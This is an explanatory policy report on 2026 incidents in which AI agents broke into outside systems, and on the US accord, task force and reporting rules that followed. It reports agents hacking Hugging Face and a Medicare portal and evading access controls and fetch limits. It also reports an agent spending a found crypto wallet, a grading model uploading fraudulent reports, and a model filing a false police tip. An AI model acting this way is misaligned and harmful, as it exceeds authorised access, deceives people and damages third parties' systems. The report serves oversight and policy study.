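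OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but staff who received an alert in June let the test continue, so the rule about pausing tests probably matters more than the improved monitoring.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, argued that training itself can reinforce cheating. Automated graders score much of a model's training, and when a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model and makes further cheating more likely. OpenAI's own review supports part of this, finding that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it.

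### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and testing and found that agents had entered other organizations' systems too. The case that drew the most attention was in Australia.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the agent's next steps from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and obtained both public and non-public data.

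OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions" of runs. It told Services Australia on September 10, in an email to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes the email as five paragraphs signed "Best". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, who said Altman did not mention the breach.

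The government then caused further delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the country's cyber intelligence agency the same day, but did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, Australian time, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

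Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologized on September 28, and *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that other Australian systems were involved besides the Medicare portal. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted that it had handled the matter badly (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

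The harm appears to have been small. Both sides said there was no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that the portal exists to give anyone anonymous access to health statistics, and that OpenAI's public account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said that the agent had also written files to a government server. OpenAI had already told Services Australia by email that the agent created "a small test file on the server", a detail missing from its public account, although Albanese's claim still looked disputed two weeks later, on September 24.

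### OpenAI's 19 cases and a British test

OpenAI set up a web page for such incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported a batch on September 16, along with a new process for employees to raise problems internally. A month later the page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June and came to light months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

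The four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right, so it did not consistently penalize the conduct.

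In another case, an agent found the keys to someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and used the wallet to pay for something it needed for a task, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on its findings.

An Anthropic model was involved in another incident in July. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic's models had also taken unintended actions on US government websites. The company called the model's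 conduct in the UK test "a severe form of dishonesty". Because a government body ran that test, a rule that covers only AI developers would miss cases like it.

The published cases are probably a small fraction of the total. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays a late September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, though many may be trivial. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that draws mostly on what companies choose to publish, warned that it could not rule out much more severe cases that companies had not disclosed or had never detected.

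### How long the delays were

| Case | Date of event | Date of discovery | Date of disclosure | Time from event to disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use Hugging Face accounts | May 13 and 26 | Staff saw related signs in late May; OpenAI pieced it together after the July attack | August 26, in the technical report | 13 to 15 weeks | OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face: by July 13. OpenAI: July 20 | Hugging Face: July 16. OpenAI: July 21 | 5 days; 10 days | Hugging Face |
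| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | June 19 | By August 12 | To the agency: September 10. To the public: September 24 | 83 days; 97 days | OpenAI |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October | About 16 weeks | OpenAI |
| Three other June cases, including the hospital data | June | August or September for at least two | Mid-October | 15 to 20 weeks | OpenAI |
| Fraudulent reports by a grading model | October 6 | By October 16 | By October 16 | 10 days at most | OpenAI |
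| UK AI Security Institute test | July | Between July and October | Detailed accounts in October | 9 to 17 weeks | The institute investigated its own test |

Press reports usually put the Medicare delay at 84 days, counting from the US date of the breach (June 18) to the Australian date of the email's arrival (September 10). The delay was 83 days when both events are dated in the same country.

Of those 83 days, OpenAI took up to 54 to find the breach and then at least 29 to report it. A promise of legal protection could have shortened the second period, when the company knew about the breach and was deciding what to say. It would have done little to shorten the first, at least directly, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. In the Hugging Face case, almost the whole delay came before OpenAI made the connection, and it told Hugging Face the same day.

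Protection might still help indirectly if companies that worried less about the consequences searched their records more thoroughly. OpenAI began its big search only after the Hugging Face attack had become public. After the search began, the gap shrank, and OpenAI published the October case within ten days.

Victims cannot be relied on to make up for late disclosure by developers. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days and reported it without knowing whose it was, but Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, nearly three months late. Relying on victims to report would have produced nothing in the Australian case, though relying on developers would have been slower in the Hugging Face case.

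### Governments respond

The Australian government responded quickly to the breach, setting up a taskforce and ordering a rapid review. The breach also strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. "We've seen those risks exposed", Albanese said after OpenAI's apology, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), though he also praised the company for being constructive since the breach became public.

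The link to American policy is harder to establish, at least before September. The June order came before the attack, and the White House announced Gold Eagle two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so neither can have been a response to it.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill dated July 23, cited the attack. But the bill's reporting requirement excluded structured testing, where the attack began, so it might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. California's existing reporting rule for AI developers did not apply.

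## September 2026: Trump's change of position and the accord with AI companies

On September 14, 2026, Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. On September 29, he signed a safety agreement with the leaders of six AI companies, who promised, among other things, to stop their models from hacking other systems. His position had changed less than these events suggest, since he still opposed binding rules in late November, as he had in mid-September.

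### What Trump said, from September to November

The September 14 posts were a response to leaders of the AI industry. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a long essay calling for slower AI development. He pointed to AI's growing ability to build its successors and to the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that weekend that slowing down would be worth the cost, and that the industry would need the government's help with international coordination.

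According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever begged for regulation that would bankrupt them. In a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would march into American cities. He also compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he has long dismissed.

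These posts were about human extinction and robot takeovers. Someone who finds both far-fetched can still worry about an agent that breaks into a health agency's website. The posts that the news agencies quoted did not dispute that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Trump also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. So he accepted government intervention when he chose it, but objected to general rules and to the people asking for them.

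More bad news about AI agents followed over the next two weeks. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16, and the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare breach on September 24. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

On the morning of September 29, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He then had lunch at the White House with leading technology executives and afterward told reporters that they had signed a voluntary accord. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", he said.

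The same day, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but in the accord and the name of the task force it just means AI, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

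At the signing, Trump said about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced the task force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, treated the task force as the next step after the accord.

In early November Trump went further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while granting that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

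Trump's November remarks are less contradictory than they seem. He ruled out regulation on November 19, but "guardrails" is a broad term that can include a voluntary pledge like the one he signed in September.

By then Trump had signed a document about hacking by AI models, set up a standing group on the subject and largely stopped mocking the people who raised it, at least in his reported remarks. Calling in the companies was less new, since White House officials had met them on August 4 to settle the terms of voluntary testing. That framework stayed secret, but Trump posted the accord on his own social network.

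### Why he moved

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump offered the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself. He did not present it as a change of mind. The explanations for the shift come mostly from reporters, who had to infer his motives from surrounding events.

Eastland (2026) gives the most direct account of the shift in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, a Bloomberg report. She wrote that Trump formed the task force once a series of breaches by rogue models had made the public so worried about a catastrophe that the administration could no longer ignore the issue. The dates partly support this. OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, and Trump was still talking about a hoax eight weeks later, so that attack alone cannot explain the shift. The disclosures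 of late September fit better, because they showed that the July attack was one of many, and one of them had embarrassed OpenAI in front of an allied government.

It is harder to tell whether the breakouts moved Trump directly or only through the voters who read about them. The September 29 meeting took place five weeks before the midterm elections, and Rugaber and colleagues described it as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Much of the anger was about data centers, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's coverage, mentioned a nationwide backlash that was forcing candidates to deal with an unfamiliar issue. Trump plainly had this in mind when he announced that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or to help cut energy costs, and predicted that data centers would become "very popular".

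The elections probably explain some of the timing and much of the talk about data centers. They explain the accord less well, since outside audits of AI models don't address a town's worries about its electricity bills. Trump also did not drop the subject after November 3. The task force met on November 12, and a week later he was still conceding that AI had "bad elements". This is some evidence that he was not only after votes, although two weeks is a short time to judge by.

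As far as outsiders can tell, Trump's advisers and friends in the industry did little to make him more worried about AI. Altman had met him at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts, but evidently did not change his mind. On the day of the posts, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast interview, and the two agreed on air that there was too much alarm about AI.

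Advisers seem to have had more influence on the form of the response, since a pledge fits the views they expressed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, and Trump added that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on September 29 the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

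Competition with China better explains what stayed the same in Trump's position than what changed, though it is often mentioned as a reason for the shift. Trump brought up China on nearly every occasion, nearly always as a reason for restraint in making rules. On September 14 he said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. On September 29 he described a race with a winner, a loser and no second place.

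The one exception was a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in the week before the accord. Trump promptly played it down, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasted his refusal to cooperate further with the progress made at the summit.

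### What the accord says

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it at length, and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, then commit to what the accord calls four layers of controls and audits:

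1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend. It does this during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
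3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the work and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord's wording on hacking reads like a description of the summer's breakouts. Earlier worries about AI and security were mostly about people misusing models, for example to write malicious software or design a pathogen. The accord also covers what a model does when nobody has told it to do harm. It applies during training, so a company can't wait until a model's release to start monitoring it. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on a model the company had never released.

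The first of the four layers already existed in some form at OpenAI in June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert but staff let the test go on. An internal team responsible for checking such decisions might have asked why. An outside auditor would probably have come too late, unless one happened to be at work that week, but could have noticed that part of the company did not know about the agents' message board.

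The board committee looks like the most useful addition. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears from safety staff and auditors directly rather than through executives is a sensible remedy for that problem. It works only if the directors understand what they hear and are willing to stop a project that the chief executive wants.

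The auditing clause is weaker than it sounds. A company is to "partner with" its auditor, which suggests that the company picks and pays the auditor. The clause sets no qualifications for auditors, no schedule for audits, and no way for anyone outside the company to see the results. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they follow published standards, a regulator inspects them, and investors read their opinions.

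### Who signed, and who did not

Besides Trump, the signers were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Altman, its chief executive, did not sign. xAI is now part of SpaceX. Unlike the other companies, Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which the others train their models.

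Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. On the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, Microsoft had published its own code of conduct, meant to keep humans in control of AI. Smaller American developers and all Chinese ones are also outside the accord, as are organizations that test other people's models, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Clayton said in November that more companies could join the accord and that he was still working with the signers on shared standards. He and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

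### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that the document is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignores it would not be fined.

Customers and investors may still hold a broken promise against a company, and so may Trump, whose administration had shown in June that it could force two Anthropic models offline. But pressure from Trump depends on his mood and would exist without any accord.

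Consumer law might also provide a way to enforce the companies' promises. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy and security as deception, and days after the signing it raised the threat of legal action against AI companies over unsafe products. It might try the same approach with a company that advertised its commitment to outside audits but never hired an auditor. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because there is no clear point at which controls stop being robust.

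Moral obligations also bind people more firmly than they bind corporations. Nvidia removed Huang as chief executive within seven weeks of the signing. The commitments should outlast him because they belong to the company, but the next chief executive will not have made them to Trump in person.

### A good start or a substitute for law?

Zuckerberg defended the accord on practical grounds, calling it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on and saying it was never meant to be the only thing the companies would do (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). That is a fair point about this group, whose members had spent September disagreeing in public about whether AI was dangerous at all. Getting both Amodei and Huang to sign was an achievement. A company that fears losing ground by spending time on audits may also worry less if its rivals have promised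 to do the same.

The accord can also take effect faster than a law. Companies can start carrying out a pledge the next day, while Congress might take years to pass a statute, and the models it was written for might no longer be in use by then. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in making models safer. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Lawmakers could learn from a year or two of voluntary audits which requirements are worth putting into law.

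Critics doubted that the companies would police themselves well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the harm to Americans. He argued that signing the accord does not change the companies' incentive to cut corners, since doing so lets them move faster while other people bear much of the harm when something goes wrong.

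The accord also contains little that is new. The companies had already taken some of its steps in some form, or had promised to. This weakens the claim that the accord will make them safer, although a promise made in public beside the president is a bit harder to drop quietly than an internal policy.

The people involved disagreed about whether the accord would lead to law or take its place. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu read as a declaration that the job was done. Trump's remark of November 19 suggests that he was closer to Sacks's view.

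The critics have the stronger argument on late disclosure. The accord's reports go to a company's own board, and none of its four layers requires the company to tell the government, the public or the victim when one of its agents breaks into a system. If OpenAI had been following the accord in June, it could have found the Medicare breach in August, briefed its directors, shown its auditor the fix and still waited until September 10 to email Services Australia without violating the accord.

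## October 2026: the task force starts work and demands immediate reports

On October 9, 2026, the task force demanded that companies immediately tell someone outside the company when one of their AI agents broke into a system. The accord, signed ten days earlier, did not require this. Trump had announced the task force only five days before the demand, and it had not yet held an official meeting.

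### Who leads the task force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Three other officials lead the task force with him. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, and Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) call all three co-chairs in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, but Stan calls Michael a vice chair.

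Trump told the task force to coordinate how federal agencies deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Congress did not create the task force, so the group cannot by itself fine a company, demand its records or order it to stop a test.

The task force's leaders have some power through their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate and sue companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. The Pentagon chooses which AI products it buys, and AI developers want its business. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not regulate companies. Kupor's authority covers government employees, so he is presumably on the task force because agencies need to hire people who understand AI.

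Some accounts date the task force to the end of September and others to October 4, because Trump set it up in stages. When he signed the accord on September 29, he spoke of a committee of about ten people. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on Sunday, October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force by name and said who would run it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* also dates the group's formation to that announcement and says the September meeting led to it. October 4 is the better date, although the task force had no charter until October 15.

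### Twenty visa applications

The task force's first case came from Anthropic, which had been testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that when the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it.

The model did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August. The forms were incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas, the kind that tourists and students use. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems. The model had used a form open to the public.

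The episode was a breakout because no one had authorized the model to deal with the State Department, but the model did not have to get past any security to do so. The 2022 reporting law would probably not have covered the episode even if it had been in force, because the department lost no data and its systems kept working.

The visa forms were one part of a larger disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts the incidents into four categories:

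- The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool with which it fetches web pages.

Only the first of these looks like hacking in the usual sense. The third comes close, depending on how the site protected the data.

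Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed on July 30 and September 9. That seems right about the harm, but it is less reassuring about the model's behavior, because a false witness statement can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on someone innocent, and the model had no way to rule that out. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic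 then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The delays followed the same pattern as OpenAI's. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, told the State Department on October 8 and contacted the task force the next day. The May application had gone unnoticed for about four months or more, and Anthropic then took between one and two and a half weeks to tell the State Department. The Philadelphia police, who received their tip in July and Anthropic's explanation in early October, complained that Anthropic had taken roughly two months to detect and report the incident. Most of that time had passed before Anthropic found it.

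### "Not optional"

The task force's leaders responded on October 9 in a statement to Axios. They told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organizations concerned, and to help anyone the incidents had harmed. They said all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the damage, work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The leaders called this process "not optional" and warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated".

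This was a clear change of tone, since the administration had praised self-policing less than two weeks earlier. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Curi and colleagues wrote that the administration's approach to regulation had until then been voluntary "at least in name".

The demand appears to have had no legal force of its own. A federal agency can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has authorized it to, and it must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments first. CISA had spent more than four years trying to turn the 2022 reporting law into a working rule. The task force cited no statute. Curi and colleagues noted that it had also not made clear how it would enforce the demand or what penalties companies would face for not reporting.

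The leaders instead cited the accord, which they called a memorandum of understanding, and told companies to "honor their obligations". The accord is a poor basis for requiring reports because it is unenforceable and doesn't require them. The demand also covered all AI companies, most of which had never signed the accord.

A sensible company would still have taken the demand seriously. The administration had already forced two Anthropic models offline that June, and the Federal Trade Commission was now threatening AI companies with legal action. Such pressure can work quickly, but it works best on incidents that officials already know about. A company that has found an incident nobody else has noticed must weigh a vague threat against the near certainty of bad headlines if it reports the incident.

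Anthropic's experience would not have encouraged such a company. Anthropic had found the incidents itself and reported them within two or three weeks. The same day, the task force publicly described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Unauthorized" is accurate, but fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have wanted a visa application filed. The word "fraudulent" was likely to alarm lawyers at other developers. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force offered no protection in return.

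The harsher approach can be defended. OpenAI had been so slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach that a polite request might have seemed too weak. Officials also had reason to be angry when the systems belonged to their own government. But Anthropic was an odd target for a warning about delayed notification, because its long delay came from failing to notice the incidents.

### What the demand left undefined

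Even a company eager to comply would have had trouble knowing what to report. "Incidents involving their models" could mean a breakout, a criminal's use of a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, or a test model that opened a web page it was not supposed to open. If developers had sent Washington all the tens of thousands of episodes reportedly under review in late September, officials would have struggled to find the serious ones.

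"Immediately" is just as unclear without a starting point. If the demand had been in place during the summer and the clock had started when a company confirmed an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach around August 12, about four weeks earlier than it did. If the clock had started with the incident itself, OpenAI would have been in violation from June 19, before its security team knew about the breach, so even an honest company could not have complied. The clock could also start when a company should have noticed the incident. That would punish poor monitoring, but it would invite arguments about what a competent team would have seen.

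"Full transparency" toward the public would also override a victim's choice to stay anonymous. A victim may have a good reason for that choice, at least until it has fixed the flaw. Anthropic did not name the organizations in its report, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned of the State Department's involvement from a department official, and of the Philadelphia police's involvement from the police themselves.

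It is hard to tell whether the demand produced more reports. OpenAI had added four cases to its public list by October 16, but it had already published several batches before the task force said anything. Developers' reports to the government may also stay private, so outsiders can't easily count them.

### The first official meeting

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15. It adopted a charter, which started a 120-day window, ending about February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, called the window short for "extremely thorny" questions.

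The members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. It will assess the risks of AI in three areas:

- **Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection.** This covers attacks on banks, power companies and the like, whether or not a person directs the AI.
- **Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps to design a vaccine, for example, might also help to design a pathogen.
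- **Model control and accountability.** Breakouts seem to belong here, since they raise the questions of how a developer keeps an agent within its limits and who answers for it when that fails.

The task force also divided up its work at the charter meeting. Clayton and Cairncross took the working group on the accord. Michael got the job of building a reporting system that developers would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a trick, such as wording a request in a certain way, that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

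Michael's assignment filled an obvious gap, because six days earlier the task force had demanded reports without providing a system to receive them. His list is very broad. Hoefer stresses the difference between a jailbreak, in which someone tries to make a model misbehave, and an incident in which nobody told the model to do what it did. After a jailbreak, the developer needs to repair its safeguards and perhaps warn competitors whose models have the same weakness. After a breakout, the most urgent step is to notify the owner of the system that the agent entered. People find new jailbreaks constantly, so a reporting system that treated every one as an incident would soon fill up with them.

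The system was also meant for developers, who might learn of an attack only after the victim did, as OpenAI had with Hugging Face, or might never learn of it. A bank or hospital that found an AI agent in its network would have had no role in Michael's system as officials described it in October.

Stan, citing Bloomberg's report of a White House account, wrote that attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. This is hard to reconcile with the statement of October 9, in which officials told companies that reporting was "not optional". The meeting was their first opportunity to discuss a rule that would have made reporting mandatory. In a CNBC interview the next day, Clayton called the meeting "very good" and said it built on the accord, which suggests that the task force still expected to rely mainly on the companies' cooperation.

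### CISA's absence

None of the task force's four leaders is from CISA or its parent department, Homeland Security. Geller noticed this the day after Trump's announcement. A month later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), he reported that officials were still not mentioning CISA when they discussed the group publicly. Experts told him that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security.

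For example, suppose a developer warns Michael's office that one of its agents has entered the control system of a small water utility. Someone has to find the right person at the utility, persuade them that the call is genuine and explain what to disconnect. Unlike the Pentagon's research office, which mostly develops military technology, CISA has advisers around the country whose job includes getting to know such people in advance.

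A developer that reported directly to a Pentagon office might also not be protected by either the 2015 sharing law or the 2022 reporting law. The 2015 law's protection from lawsuits generally depends on using Homeland Security's channel. The president can open another channel at a different agency, but the law expressly rules out the Pentagon. The 2022 law's protections were written for reports to CISA. Michael could avoid much of this problem by having CISA receive the reports, even if his own office designed the system.

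The administration's best answer is that the task force coordinates agencies and does not replace them, which is how Trump described its job on October 4. A coordinating body can bring in CISA whenever it needs to, so CISA may have been involved in the work despite its absence from public discussions. CISA was also working on AI elsewhere. It supported Gold Eagle, and on October 16 it joined two other agencies in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing.

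That answer is less convincing because the task force has so much to do with infrastructure. Trump put infrastructure organizations in its remit, and its first commissioned report covers their protection. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in 2025, which may help explain why the White House gave the leading roles to others, but that loss does not show that the others could do CISA's job.

Geller's October article also raised the question of expertise. None of the four leaders made his career in cybersecurity or AI research. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Kupor was an executive at a venture capital firm, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Senior officials rarely do technical work themselves, though, and Clayton and Michael can call on agencies with many specialists. The leaders' experience may even help with a reporting system, which depends on knowing how companies decide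 what to disclose. Disclosure rules were a large part of Clayton's job at the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the group needs someone with the standing to tell its leaders that a plan won't work technically.

### The testing center and the White House

Some of the government's most relevant specialists work at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center. On November 8, four days before the task force's November meeting, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This had raised concerns about the center's independence, according to the headline of the story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

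The White House could always have given the center instructions through the commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, so the center never had the independence of a court. An informal arrangement mainly changes how easily anyone can trace those instructions. A formal Commerce Department order to soften or delay a finding about a favored company's model might leave a document for Congress or an inspector general to find, while a phone call from the White House might not.

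There are innocent reasons for a direct line. Officials had struggled to respond to Mythos, and slow reports from the center through the Commerce Department would not have helped them. If a model attacked an outside system during a government test, the White House would want to know within hours. An open, written arrangement could be just as fast and limit what White House staff may ask for.

The arrangement could also make developers less willing to share information. They let the center examine unreleased models on the understanding that technical staff will use the results to assess risks. The White House task force had just publicly rebuked Anthropic for incidents the company had reported itself. Because the testing is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing result to reach political officials within a day might give the center less access.

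## The reporting rules for AI developers in autumn 2026

When Emil Michael began designing the task force's reporting system in October 2026, AI developers already had to report some incidents in California and the European Union. Similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Fischer and Presta (2026) noted that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. They added that the older breach-notification laws usually apply when personal data is exposed, and that most of the attacks by AI agents had exposed none.

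### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

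The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
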